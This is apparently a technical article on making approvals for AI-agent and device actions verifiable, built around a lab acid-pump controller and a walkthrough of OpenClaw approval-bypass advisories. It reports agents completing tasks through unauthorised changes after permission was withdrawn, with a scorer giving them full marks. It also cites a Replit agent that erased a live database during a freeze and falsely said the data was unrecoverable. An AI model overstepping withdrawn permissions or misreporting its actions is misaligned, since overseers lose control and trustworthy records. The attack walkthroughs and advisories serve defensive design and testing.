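A single approval must satisfy every condition. Suppose the chemist signs approval 3 while the flask holds water. A colleague adds a base, so she signs approval 4 for the new contents. She later withdraws approval 4 but forgets to withdraw approval 3. A controller that checks the conditions separately finds that approval 3 is still in force and that approval 4 describes the flask correctly, so it dispenses acid that neither approval allows. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling and prevents it by making every piece of evidence name the approval it belongs to. The study found pooling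 only in cases built to produce it.

The evidence from real products comes from 17 published security advisories about flaws that the vendors have fixed: 13 in OpenClaw, two in Cursor and two in Claude Code, all of them AI agent products. In 12, nothing changed after the approval. The product simply did something the approval had never covered:

| What differed from the approval | Advisories |
|---|---|
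| The program or its arguments | 4 |
| Arguments that the approver never saw | 2 |
| The folder | 2 |
| The machine | 2 |
| The environment variables | 1 |
| The version of a plugin | 1 |

In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on changed: a script, the search path for programs, a link to a folder, a command in a settings file, or the policy itself. For these five, the controller has to check the current state just before it acts. For the other 12, checking again would make no difference unless the approval recorded more or the node compared more of the approval with the order.

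The advisories don't show how common such flaws are, because Santos-Grueiro chose and classified them, and most concern one product. Several involved standing "allow always" approvals that recorded too little. Santos-Grueiro would accept a standing approval only if its issuer derives a separate approval for each exact effect. The laboratory's rule-checking program for water could derive these approvals within limits the chemist has signed.

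### How agents behaved when approvals changed

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether AI agents would notice a change themselves. Five models worked through 18 tasks on simulated services, under instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The agent received no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool for checking the status. The table gives the runs in which the agent completed its task through an unauthorised change:

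| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The agent could not detect some of the silent changes. Others were visible through its ordinary reading tools, but it often went ahead anyway. Notices worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool mainly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which consulted it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused many of the requests, so its results come from a selected group of runs.

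In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an existing test of AI agents, the experimenter withdrew permission just before the first change. Four of the models made the unauthorised change in all three tasks, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

Even an attentive agent can't catch a change that comes after its last turn. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, runs an approved action without checking the approval again. In 23 runs where the approval lapsed before execution, it carried out all 28 unauthorised writes. A version that rechecked the approval refused all 28.

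Agents could often continue safely after a refusal. In a coding experiment, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish bug fixes after losing permission for the production site without being told. The protected service refused all 12 attempts. In 11 cases, the agent then published to a test site, which its instructions allowed and for which it had a separate approval. In the other case, it stopped.

### Checking and acting in one step

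In Santos-Grueiro's most useful experiment for a node's designer, separate services controlled the approval and the resource, and the approval changed while the resource stayed the same. Checking only the resource's version missed every withdrawal. Asking the approval service again caught withdrawals made before that check, but missed every one made between the check and the write. Each result was the same in all 15 runs.

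The remedy was a *reservation*. The approval service checks the approval and issues a short-lived, single-use pass for the exact effect. The resource service uses up the pass in the same indivisible database operation as the write. No unauthorised write went through with this arrangement. The selection software added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds compared with a simpler authorisation program, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

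Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify three results. First, the selection procedure never mixes parts of different justifications. Second, if every write passes through the protected service, and each check and its write happen as one indivisible step, then every write has a valid justification when it happens. Third, a reservation can be used only once, and only for the effect it names. The proofs cover an abstract model, not the software in the experiments. They assume that the policy lists every relevant fact and that the parties issuing evidence are honest, and they don't cover crashes.

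Pump 3 can't fully meet the condition about indivisible writes, because recording a dose and dispensing it are separate events. Even if the controller checks the approval just before it starts the motor, a gap of perhaps a few milliseconds remains. The approval could also be withdrawn while the acid is flowing. Stopping at 2 ml may be better or worse than finishing the dose, so the laboratory should decide in advance which the controller does.

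### Withdrawing an approval from an offline node

A reservation can still work after the approval behind it is withdrawn. If the reservation lasts for a time τ and each clock is within ε of the true time, it may work for up to τ + 2ε after it is issued. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set to expire at tick 12. The approval was withdrawn at tick 11, but the reservation still worked at tick 12 and failed at tick 13.

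The signature on every approval that a node can check offline stays valid even after the chemist changes her mind or reports her key stolen. HARP requires a node to reject decisions from a revoked key immediately, but an offline node can't do so until it learns of the revocation. Schrock states that an offline check shows that a record is authentic, not that it is current. If the policy requires a current status and the verifier can't get one, the draft's result is "indeterminate", which never counts as a pass.

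A compromised dispatcher can also keep an online pump from learning that an approval was withdrawn by dropping the message that announces it. The controller therefore needs recent evidence that the approval still stands. Suppose the approval service signs a dated list of withdrawn approvals and keys every 30 seconds, and pump 3 refuses acid orders when its newest list is more than 2 minutes old. A withdrawn approval can then work for about 2 minutes plus the clock tolerance, or until it expires if that comes first. If the pump loses its connection, it stops accepting acid orders after about 2 minutes.

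A thief with a stolen key can also date a new approval to before the theft. Expiry limits the danger at the pump, which rejects a 15-minute approval dated yesterday whatever the list shows. It doesn't protect an auditor who examines the record a month later. Schrock requires independent evidence of when the signature existed, such as an entry in a log that someone else had already countersigned.

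How long an approval should last depends on how often the node can connect. A pump in the main laboratory can fetch a new list every 30 seconds. If a pump at a field station connects once a day and has to work in between, its approvals must last a day, and the chemist can't withdraw one until the next connection. For acid, she may prefer that the pump wait until it next connects.

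## In what order should a node run the checks?

Most checks on an acid order only read data, so pump 3's controller could run them in any sequence and reach the same answer. But using up the nonce changes which orders the controller will accept later, so the controller should do it after all the other checks have passed and before the motor turns.

### The full procedure

The controller keeps its own name, a list of approvers' keys, the laboratory's rules, a recent list of withdrawn approvals and keys, and the nonces it has accepted. Its clock may differ from the chemist's by up to e.

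```
1. refuse if the message is longer than 16 KiB
   envelope = strict_parse(message)

2. key = stored_keys[envelope.key_id]
   refuse unless key verifies the signature over the approval's exact bytes
   approval = strict_parse(those bytes)

3. refuse unless approval.audience = node_name
   refuse unless approval.start - e <= now <= approval.end + e

4. job = private copy of the order, program, settings and files
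   refuse unless digest(job) = approval.payload_digest
   order = strict_parse(the order's bytes in job)

5. refuse unless approval.decision = "approve"
   refuse unless approval.policy = digest(local_rules)
   refuse unless local_rules let key.owner approve this order
                 for approval.requester
   refuse if the withdrawal list is too old, or names the key or approval
   refuse unless every precondition in the approval holds

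6. add (key, nonce) to permanent storage if absent, in one atomic step
   if it was already there: do not run; return the stored result
                            if the approval is identical, else refuse

7. run job, using the parsed order and the copied files

8. sign the outcome, store it beside the nonce and send it
```

A missing key, an error, a timeout or a crash in steps 1 to 6 counts as a refusal. *An External Verifier Contract for Agent Authorization Decisions* (Kondoju, 2026) applies this rule to programs that ask a separate verifier whether an AI agent may act. If the verifier prints "allow" and then exits with an error, the program must treat the answer as "deny". This Internet-Draft also limits requests to 1 MiB. The pump can use a much lower limit because its program and calibration file are already on the controller.

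The acceptance rule combines steps 1 to 6 into one condition:

Accept = Size ∧ Form ∧ Signature ∧ Audience ∧ Time ∧ Digest ∧ Authority ∧ Current ∧ New

The symbol ∧ means "and", so one false term is enough for a refusal. *Form* means every strict parse succeeds. *Authority* means the approver said yes and the current rules allow her to approve this order. *Current* means nobody has withdrawn the approval or the key, and the preconditions hold. *New* means the controller has just added the nonce, which wasn't already present.

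*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a similar rule for a program that makes approved changes to cloud systems on behalf of AI agents. One of its eight terms requires that something on the path to the change can enforce every limit in the approval. Likewise, if an approval for the pump says "only below 30 °C" and the controller has no thermometer, the controller must refuse the order instead of ignoring the condition.

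### Why the nonce comes last

Suppose the controller recorded the nonce as used before checking the signature. An outsider on the laboratory network could copy the nonce from a waiting order and send it with an invalid signature. The controller would refuse the forgery, but it would then refuse the chemist's real order as a repeat. If she numbered her orders with a counter instead, one forged message numbered 1,000,000 would block every order up to that number.

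*IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) lets a receiver look up a packet's sequence number before checking the packet's integrity, which saves work on duplicates. But the receiver may update its record of sequence numbers only after the integrity check succeeds. The IETF's *The Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Protocol Version 1.3* has the same rule about updates. It also recommends that the receiver decrypt and authenticate a DTLS record before even looking up its sequence number, because the timing of an early rejection could reveal that number.

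A valid signature isn't enough reason to record the nonce as used, either. Someone who can copy messages might attach the chemist's real approval to a 50 ml order and get it to the pump before the real 5 ml order. The signature would verify, and the controller would refuse the 50 ml order only when it compared the digests. If it had already recorded the nonce, it would refuse the real order too.

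*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposed protocol for messages between AI agents, records the nonce earlier. The receiver checks the signature and the recipient, then records the nonce before checking whether the sender has authority for the request. Ghosh argues that a message that fails the authority check would fail again if resent. This order works in PCM because the signature covers the whole message, so nobody can send the same nonce with different contents. At the pump, however, the order travels alongside the approval, and some refusals are temporary, such as when Pump 5 has not yet delivered the water.

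The controller must still record the nonce before it starts the motor, so that neither a second copy of the command nor a retry after a crash can start another dose. Kondoju forbids recording after acting, but concedes that ordinary external tests can't show which came first, because a program that does both before it replies looks correct in either order. The laboratory therefore has to cut the controller's power between the two steps and check what it does after restarting.

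He and Yu simulated 50 crashes. In the 25 that happened before the program had contacted the cloud service, no change went through. In the other 25, the program queried the service afterwards to find out whether the change had happened, and it recorded every outcome correctly without making any change twice. With a pump, there is no way to check how much acid reached the flask unless the flask sits on a balance. Some proofs avoid the problem by assumption. *ZK-ACE* (2026), a design for authorising blockchain transactions, proves that nobody can replay a transaction, provided that recording the nonce and executing the transaction are a single indivisible step. A blockchain can meet that condition, but recording a nonce and running a pump are always separate steps.

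The order of the other checks affects the amount of computation and the clarity of the logs more than safety. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for tracing an agent's authority back to a person, checks expiry before the signature. This is harmless because reading a date changes nothing, but the log may then list a forged approval as "expired". Checking the signature first ensures that any later refusal concerns something an approver actually signed. It also stops outsiders from making the controller hash large files.

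The checks for withdrawals and preconditions should come late because their results can change at any moment. These checks may also be slow. In He and Yu's tests, looking up the current state of the cloud system took 43% of the added time in one workload and 62% in the other. If step 4 or 5 takes more than a moment, the controller should read its clock again just before step 6, in case the approval has expired.

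### One order and five attacks

Suppose the chemist approves 5 ml of acid from pump 3, valid from 14:00 to 14:15. The order reaches the controller at 14:02, and e is 5 seconds. The values below are invented, and the digests and nonces are shortened.

| Step | What the controller does with the genuine order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Measures 3 KiB and parses the envelope |
| 2 | Finds key 2 in its list and verifies the chemist's signature |
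| 3 | Reads "pump 3" as the audience and confirms that 14:02 is within the validity period |
| 4 | Computes the digest 9c41…e7 and finds the same value in the approval |
| 5 | Confirms that key 2's owner may approve up to 10 ml of acid under version 12 of the rules, that a 20-second-old list shows no withdrawal, and that pump 5 has signed for the water |
| 6 | Adds nonce 7f3a…08, to keep until 14:15:05, and records "started" |
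| 7 | Turns the motor 2,000 steps, at 400 steps per millilitre |
| 8 | Signs and sends "5 ml dispensed at 14:02" |

An intruder in the dispatcher now tries five attacks:

| Attack | What arrives | Step that refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | An exact copy at 14:03 | 6: the nonce is already there, so the controller returns the first report |
| 50 ml | The chemist's approval with a 50 ml order | 4: the digest is 51d0…3b |
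| Wrong pump | The 5 ml order, sent to pump 4 | 3, at pump 4: the audience is pump 3 |
| Expired | An unused 5 ml order, held until Friday | 3: the approval ended at 14:15 |
| Unapproved | An order marked "approved", with no signature | 2: there is nothing to verify |

The intruder can adapt, but the order then fails another step. If the intruder changes the digest in the approval to match the 50 ml order, the chemist's signature is no longer valid and the order fails step 2. If the intruder instead signs the unapproved order with the dispatcher's key, it may pass step 2, because the controller might store that key to log who relayed each order. It then fails step 5, because the dispatcher isn't authorized to approve acid.

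An identical retry after 14:15 fails at step 3, before the node looks up the stored result. A dispatcher that was offline for an hour therefore needs a separate query that can look up an old result but can't start the motor.

The signed result matters because other reports may be wrong. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a July 2025 case in which an AI coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data, and its account was the only record of what it had done.

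The design by He and Yu signs refusals as well as results, and each refusal names the check that failed. For the pump, signing refusals makes sense after step 2. Before then, anyone could fill the controller's storage with refusals by sending junk, so the controller should count those messages without storing a refusal for each. The IETF likewise recommends that receivers silently discard invalid records in most cases.

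### Removing one check at a time

The next table shows what happens if the laboratory removes one check and keeps the rest. In each case, the attacker controls the dispatcher but not the chemist's key. Pumps 3 and 4 have identical software and calibration files. If the files differed, step 4 would also catch an order sent to the wrong pump, but only by luck. "Runs" means the attack succeeds, and a dash means the controller refuses it.

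| Check removed | Repeated | 50 ml | Wrong pump | Expired | Unapproved | Signed by the water approver | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Signature | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Audience | – | – | Runs | – | – | – | – |
| Validity period | Runs after 14:15:05 | – | – | Runs | – | – | – |
| Digest | – | Runs | – | – | – | – | – |
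| Approver's authority | – | – | – | – | – | Runs | – |
| Withdrawal | – | – | – | – | – | – | Runs |
| Nonce | Runs | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Without the signature check, the attacker can rewrite the approval, so every other check compares the order with values the attacker chose. Removing the validity check also weakens the nonce check, because the controller deletes the nonce at 14:15:05 and a later copy would look new.

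The matrix follows from the procedure, but researchers have found the same pattern in other designs. Lan and colleagues found it when they removed the nonce and context checks from their payment verifier. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) used Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. When the model no longer used up each approval, only the single-use guarantee failed. When a shared-key MAC replaced the approver's passkey, the only thing lost was the ability to prove to outsiders who had approved.

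*Actions with Receipts* (2026) tested software that audits agents' actions after they happen. Removing one property cut detection of the matching attack to between 1.6% and 6.3% and left detection of unrelated attacks unchanged. This supports keeping the checks separate, though the software examined records and didn't stop actions.

He and Yu sent their program 1,000 cases of each of nine attacks and faults, and it rejected all of them. This shows the code followed its rules in those cases. Because the designers also chose the cases, the test gives little evidence of how the program would handle attacks they hadn't thought of.

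The laboratory can test its own controller with messages that each fail exactly one check. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which obtains a permit for an invoice marked "paid" and presents that permit with a different invoice marked "cancelled". For the pump, each test message should carry a valid signature from a test key. Otherwise step 2 will refuse every message and the later steps will go untested.

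### Where the keys and rules come from

Each check is only as trustworthy as the stored data it uses. The dispatcher must have no way to change the controller's keys, software, name, rules, clock or nonces. If it could change the keys or software, an intruder in the dispatcher could approve any dose. Renaming the controller "pump 4" would make it accept pump 4's orders, and setting its clock back would make it accept expired ones.

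A new controller has no key to verify signatures with, so its first key can't arrive in a signed message. A technician can install that key over a cable before the controller joins the network. She enters the name "pump 3" and the public keys of two administrators. The controller generates its own key pair for signing results, and she copies the public key to the chemist's software.

Some devices instead accept the first key that reaches them over the network. In the laboratory, that key could easily come from an intruder in the dispatcher. *Approve What, Exactly?* found a similar attack on people's accounts. When the model no longer protected enrolment, an agent registered the first key for an unused account and then approved its own actions.

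Connecting to every device by cable is impractical for a company with thousands of them. BRSKI, an IETF standard, lets the manufacturer sign a voucher identifying the owner's network that a new device should trust. The device checks the voucher with a key installed at the factory, so the owner has to trust the manufacturer too.

The controller must refuse every order until it has an approver's key. Kondoju states this explicitly, because a careless program might treat an empty list of trusted keys as "no restrictions". Ghosh warns that many signature libraries accept certain malformed public keys, for which anyone can forge a signature on any message. The controller should also reject such keys when someone tries to install them.

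Chemists join, leave and lose their phones, so the list has to change. The two administrators can sign a new list that shows what each key's owner may approve, and the dispatcher can deliver it. The controller accepts the new list only if both signatures verify, the list is meant for pump 3, and its version number is higher than the current list's. Without the version check, the dispatcher could resend last year's list and restore the key of a chemist who has left.

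The laboratory should protect rules and software updates in the same way. The administrators need their keys only a few times a year, so they can keep them offline. Those keys shouldn't be able to approve acid, and the chemist's key shouldn't be able to change the list.

### When refusing is dangerous

Refusing an order for acid is normally safe because the motor stays still, but refusing an order to stop leaves the motor running. A controller that failed closed on every message could keep pumping acid into an overflowing flask because the stop order had the wrong timestamp.

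For a safety action, the laboratory should consider which mistake is worse. Obeying a false order to stop pump 3 may spoil an experiment, but refusing a genuine one may injure someone, so anyone should be able to stop the pump without an approval, an expiry time or a nonce. Repeating the order does no harm because the motor has already stopped. Restarting the pump needs a new approval that passes all the checks.

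An attacker could abuse this rule to keep interrupting the laboratory's work. If that becomes a problem, the laboratory can require a listed key for stop orders sent over the network, provided it also has a physical stop button that anyone can press. The button should cut the motor's power directly, so that it works even when the controller's software has frozen.

Orders approved before the emergency may still be waiting when the pump restarts. He and Yu cancel them all with a shared counter. Every approval contains the counter's value at the time of approval, and raising the counter invalidates all earlier approvals. In their tests this took up to 5.2 seconds, because the program fetched the latest value only every 5 seconds. If pump 3's controller keeps its own counter and raises it whenever someone stops the pump, the old orders become invalid immediately.

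The laboratory has to choose a safe state for each device and install that choice along with the rules, because stopping isn't always safe. For example, a pump that circulates cooling water around a reaction should probably keep running when it loses contact with the dispatcher, since stopping it may let the flask overheat.

Some safety actions start something instead of stopping it. The chemist can approve these in advance, for example by signing an instruction to open the cooling valve if the flask goes above 80 °C. The valve's controller stores the instruction and can act without the chemist or the network. The thermometer should be wired to that controller, because a reading that comes through the dispatcher could be false.

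An emergency may also require an action that nobody approved in advance, when the normal procedure can't finish. UT Austin warns that an unavailable operator must never count as permission. Many organisations have a "break-glass" procedure for such cases. In He and Yu's version, a human operator signs an override with credentials that no agent can use. The program verifies the signature, checks the action against a separate emergency policy, raises an alert and keeps a permanent record.

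At pump 3, an override could let the controller accept an out-of-date withdrawal list or proceed without a second approver. It shouldn't skip the digest, audience or nonce checks, which work without a network and still prevent a wrong or double dose. An override can't help if the verification software has crashed, because that software has to check the operator's signature. Someone then has to close the valve or add the neutraliser by hand.

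## What went wrong when OpenClaw sent approved commands to remote nodes?

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that lets an AI model run commands on its owner's computers. Until February 2026, a computer connected to it skipped its own approval step if a message contained a field marking the command as approved. Clients without the right to approve commands could set that field. The developers fixed this in the dispatcher. Over the next two months, they fixed several other flaws, in which an approval left out something that affected what the computer would do.

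### The agent, the gateway and the nodes

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, receives the user's messages from apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, runs the AI agent and passes on the agent's commands. OpenClaw describes nodes as companion devices that connect to the gateway. A phone might offer its camera, and a server might run shell commands through a program called a node host. Operators, the people in charge of the system, can require commands to wait for their approval. The agent is the requester, the gateway the dispatcher, the node host the executing node and the operator the approver. In the laboratory, pump 3's controller would be a node host.

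An operator has to pair each new node with the gateway. The node presents a device identity, and the operator approves both the device and the list of commands it offers. If the list includes shell commands, the operator needs administrator permission. Other clients have narrower permissions. `operator.write` lets a client send commands to nodes, and `operator.approvals` lets it answer approval requests.

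Each node host also stores its own rules, which can block all commands, allow those on a list or require an operator's approval. When a command needs approval, the gateway notifies the operators' apps, collects the decision and, if the command is approved, forwards it to the node.

### A field that said "approved"

In early 2026, the requester relayed the operator's decision to the node. The code changes in OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): bind system.run approvals to exec approvals* show the old sequence. The software around the agent sent a command, and a node that required approval refused it. The software then asked the gateway for an operator's decision. If the operator agreed, the software sent the command again with a field called `approved` set to true.

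The node couldn't distinguish a real approval from a forged one. According to GCVE's *GHSA-GV46-4XFQ-JV58* (2026), a database copy of the project's advisory, the gateway passed whatever fields a client supplied to the node. The node skipped its approval step if it found `approved` or a related field containing the decision. A client with `operator.write` could therefore run any command on such a node without an operator seeing it. The attacker still had to log in to the gateway, for example with a leaked token.

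This flaw, CVE-2026-28466, could give an attacker full control of developers' workstations and of the servers that build and test their software. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-28466 Detail* lists a severity of 9.4 out of 10 on the CVSS 4.0 scale. The security company VulnCheck assigned that score, and NIST hadn't published its own when the entry last changed in March. The score is high partly because the attack works over a network, requires only limited permissions and needs no action from a user.

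If the laboratory's pumps worked this way, anyone who could send orders through the dispatcher could mark a 50 ml order as approved. The gateway was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Authenticating the gateway wouldn't have helped, because the real gateway delivered the false claim.

GitLab's list of OpenClaw advisories includes another gateway flaw of this kind. A client without `operator.approvals` could answer approval requests by sending `/approve` in a chat message. The gateway would have refused the same request if the client had made it directly, but it handled the chat command through an internal client with more privileges. A node that required an operator's signature would have refused the commands in both cases.

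### What the fix changed

OpenClaw fixed CVE-2026-28466 in version 2026.2.14. All the changes GCVE lists under the fix are in the gateway, which now removes the approval fields from whatever a client sends. If the client claims to have an approval, the gateway looks up its own record of the operator's decision and adds the fields back only if the record matches the command. It also forwards only a fixed set of fields, so clients can't send other control fields through it.

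The developers added automated tests. In one, a client sends a forged approval, and the test confirms that nothing reaches the node. In another, the operator allows a command once but the client claims permanent permission, and the test confirms that the gateway forwards "once". The stand-in node in these tests reports success for every request, so the tests cover only the gateway.

The fix stops an attacker who controls an ordinary client but not one who controls the gateway, because the node still receives a field marking the command as approved and acts on it. A node no longer has to trust every client that can send it commands, but it does have to trust the gateway.

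The gateway's new check was also incomplete. It compared the command's text, folder, agent and chat session with the approval record, but ignored environment variables. It confirmed that the approval was for a node, but not which one. It also compared the command as a single line of text, which can hide where one argument ends and the next begins. All three gaps led to further advisories.

The function that made the comparison also didn't mark a one-time approval as used. Until the record expired, nothing in the function would have stopped the same client from repeating the command and making pump 3 deliver a second 5 ml.

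### What the approvals left out

An approval to run a command on one OpenClaw node also worked on other nodes under the same gateway, according to OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. OpenClaw now stores the node's identifier with the approval and refuses to run the command on any other node.

OpenClaw's approvals twice failed to control which environment variables reached a command. OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026) describes how someone with access to an approval's identifier could reuse the approval with different variables. OpenClaw responded by including a hash of the variables in the approval. However, according to OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026), the code that recorded the approval and the code that ran the command converted variable names differently, so some names that Windows accepts were missing from the approval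 but still reached the program.

The arguments could differ because a message contained the command in two forms, as one line of text and as a list of arguments. Sonatype explains that the node could check one form against its rules and run the other. This affected only nodes that allowed listed programs and asked for approval to run others. OpenClaw's fix makes both the gateway and the node compare the two forms, so in this case the node does check for itself.

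An approval could also name a program without fixing which file that name referred to. If the search path changed between approval and execution, the node could run a different program, according to GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026). Averlon's *CVE-2026-32978* reports that OpenClaw also didn't tie approvals to a script's contents for certain programs that run scripts, including tsx and jiti. An attacker could get a harmless script approved and then rewrite the file before it ran.

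Operators could also approve text that didn't match the command. OSV's *CVE-2026-32971* (2026) describes an approval screen that showed a shell command extracted from the arguments, while the node ran the full arguments. GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) describes how OpenClaw trimmed spaces from the displayed text and used that text to identify the approved command. The node ran the untrimmed version, which could refer to a different program.

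The scores for the search-path flaw come from VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.1* and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25128* (2026).

| Fact that the approval failed to bind | Advisory | Fixed in | Severity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node identity | GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj | 2026.2.23 | 6.9, medium | OSV |
| Environment variables | CVE-2026-32058 | 2026.2.26 | Medium in the text, low in the database label | OSV |
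| Environment variables with Windows-compatible names | GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47 | 2026.4.2 | 6.9, medium | OSV |
| Exact arguments | CVE-2026-26325 | 2026.2.14 | No score given | Sonatype |
| Program found through PATH | CVE-2026-31997 | 2026.3.1 | 4.4, medium, or 8.7, high | VulnCheck; Positive Technologies |
| Script contents | CVE-2026-32978 | 2026.3.11 | 8.1 | Averlon |
| Text shown to the approver | CVE-2026-32971 | 2026.3.11 | 7.3, high | OSV |
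| Text shown to the approver, with spaces trimmed | GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq | 2026.2.25 | 8.8, high | GitLab |

The severity ratings are a poor guide to which flaw matters most because they depend on assumptions about the attacker. For the search-path flaw, VulnCheck assumed that the attacker already had access to the machine and needed a user's help, whereas Positive Technologies assumed an attack over the network by someone with no permissions. The project's own ratings depend on whom it trusts. In OSV's *GHSA-2fgq-7j6h-9rm4*, which concerns another flaw with environment variables, the developers chose "medium" because the attacker must already be able to run commands on the node. A laboratory that wants protection from clients with that ability might rate the flaw higher.

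### The stored plan

OpenClaw's main response was to fix the details of a command before anyone approves it. The documentation and code describe this sequence:

1. OpenClaw sends the proposed command to the node, and the node returns a plan with the exact list of arguments, the folder, the agent and the chat session.
2. The approval request has to include this plan, and the gateway rejects a request without one.
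3. The operator approves or refuses, and the gateway keeps the plan with the decision.
4. If the client later changes the command, folder, agent or session, the gateway refuses to forward the command.
5. Otherwise the gateway sends the stored plan to the node, not the client's latest version.

Having the node prepare the plan makes sense because only it can tell which file on its disk a program name refers to. If the plan contains the name `tr`, OpenClaw replaces it with a full path such as `/usr/bin/tr`. But a path doesn't depend on the file's contents as a digest would, so an attacker can still overwrite the file.

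OpenClaw 2026.2.26 introduced a *versioned binding*, a labelled record of what an approval covers, including the arguments, folder, agent, session and a hash of the environment variables. Earlier versions fell back on looser matching when an approval lacked this record, but 2026.2.26 refuses the command if the record is missing or doesn't match. OpenClaw's *refactor!: remove versioned system-run approval contract* soon dropped the version labels but kept the binding compulsory.

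The node also tries to tie the approval to the contents of a script. OpenClaw's *Run a node host* calls this "best-effort" and limits it to one file. OpenClaw refuses to run a script command under an approval if it can't identify exactly one file, or if that file changes before the command runs. At pump 3, this could protect a dispensing script, but not a calibration file that the script opens.

Some environment variables can make a permitted program start another one. OSV's *GHSA-j425-whc4-4jgc* describes a case of this that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.3.7. Nodes now ignore changes to the search path and remove a long list of dangerous variables. For commands that start a shell, they accept only a short list of harmless ones, such as the language setting. Accepting only listed variables is safer because the developers don't have to anticipate every dangerous name.

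The hardening also introduced a flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026) reports that version 2026.3.1 rewrote the arguments of some approved commands and changed their meaning. An operator could approve a harmless command and the node could run a local script instead. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-29608* gives this flaw a score of 5.4. If a node has to convert a command, it should do so before the operator sees it, then run exactly what the operator approved.

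Similar problems continued into July, when GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026) described nodes that checked a command against a list of safe programs before the shell expanded it. The expansion could turn a harmless-looking argument into the name of a file to open. GitLab's older list of flaws includes a very similar one. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces the flaws in OpenClaw's command rules to the shared assumption that software can determine what a command will do by analysing its text.

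### The developers' view of approvals

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* tells operators to treat the gateway and its nodes as "one operator trust domain", and OpenClaw's developers don't claim that approvals protect a node from its gateway. Anyone who has logged in to the gateway, or who acts through it on a paired node, counts as a trusted operator. Approvals help prevent commands that the operator didn't intend, but they aren't meant to separate users who distrust each other. Such users should run separate gateways. By default, a node now runs commands without asking for approval.

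The same page lists common misreadings of the design, including the idea that the gateway needs a signature on every message to be secure.

This is a reasonable position for someone who runs the gateway and all the nodes on her own machines. An intruder in the gateway would already have access to her messages and her agent's tools. Signed approvals would give her another key to look after, and she can catch many of the agent's mistakes with an ordinary approval prompt.

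The position is harder to defend when the agent might be hijacked. OpenClaw's developers tell operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model, and to limit the damage. But the default settings let the agent run commands on the gateway's machine without approval, and anyone who can change the gateway's files counts as a trusted operator. A hijacked agent with that access might be able to alter the settings or records that approvals depend on. For stronger protection, the developers recommend sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands.

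The developers also treated CVE-2026-28466 as a real vulnerability, although an attacker had to be logged in to exploit it. According to a comment in the code, the fix prevents users with only `operator.write` from bypassing approvals. So the developers want the gateway to enforce its clients' different permissions, even if they don't promise to isolate hostile users.

OpenClaw's trust model wouldn't suit the laboratory's acid pump, because the chemist, the planner and the administrator of the dispatcher have different rights.

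### Can a node check the operator's decision itself?

In the design that OpenClaw documents, a node can't verify for itself that an operator approved a particular request. OpenClaw says that node hosts enforce approvals from a database on their own disks, but this database contains rules, such as which programs may run without asking. The operator's answer to a particular request still reaches the node through the gateway. The documentation mentions no operator signature for the node to check and no list of operators' public keys. The code that introduced the stored plan still used an `approved` field to convey the decision.

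OpenClaw uses cryptographic keys to identify nodes and gateways, but not to prove that an operator approved a command. Each node host has a key pair that identifies it to the gateway. A node can also store a fingerprint of the gateway's certificate so that it connects only to the right gateway.

The node's own rules give it some independence, because they take precedence when they are stricter than the gateway's. A node that blocks all commands should therefore refuse even an approved one. But OpenClaw lets operators edit these rules remotely through the gateway, so an intruder who controlled the gateway could probably relax the rules and then send the command. With another optional setting, the node takes a list of permitted programs from the gateway.

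Operators can reduce this risk by restricting which commands a node offers. A node that only shares chat sessions, for instance, doesn't need to offer shell commands. A node that has to run shell commands might leave out the command for editing its rules, although OpenClaw doesn't present this as a defence against a compromised gateway. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a related setting, which lists the folders that the gateway may choose for a session, isn't "a boundary against a compromised Gateway".

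OpenClaw already has several parts needed for independent verification. The node prepares the plan, and pairing could give the node an operator's public key. The operator's phone could then sign the plan along with the other fields an approval needs. The node would also have to refuse changes made through the gateway to its keys and rules.

### What one product can show

OpenClaw shows that a deployed product can accept an unsupported claim of approval, and that fixing the dispatcher can leave the node just as dependent on the dispatcher. An approval also has to cover many facts. A signature would have stopped a client from inventing an approval, but it wouldn't by itself have prevented any of the eight flaws in the table. For example, if the signed plan leaves out the environment variables, the signature remains valid when they change.

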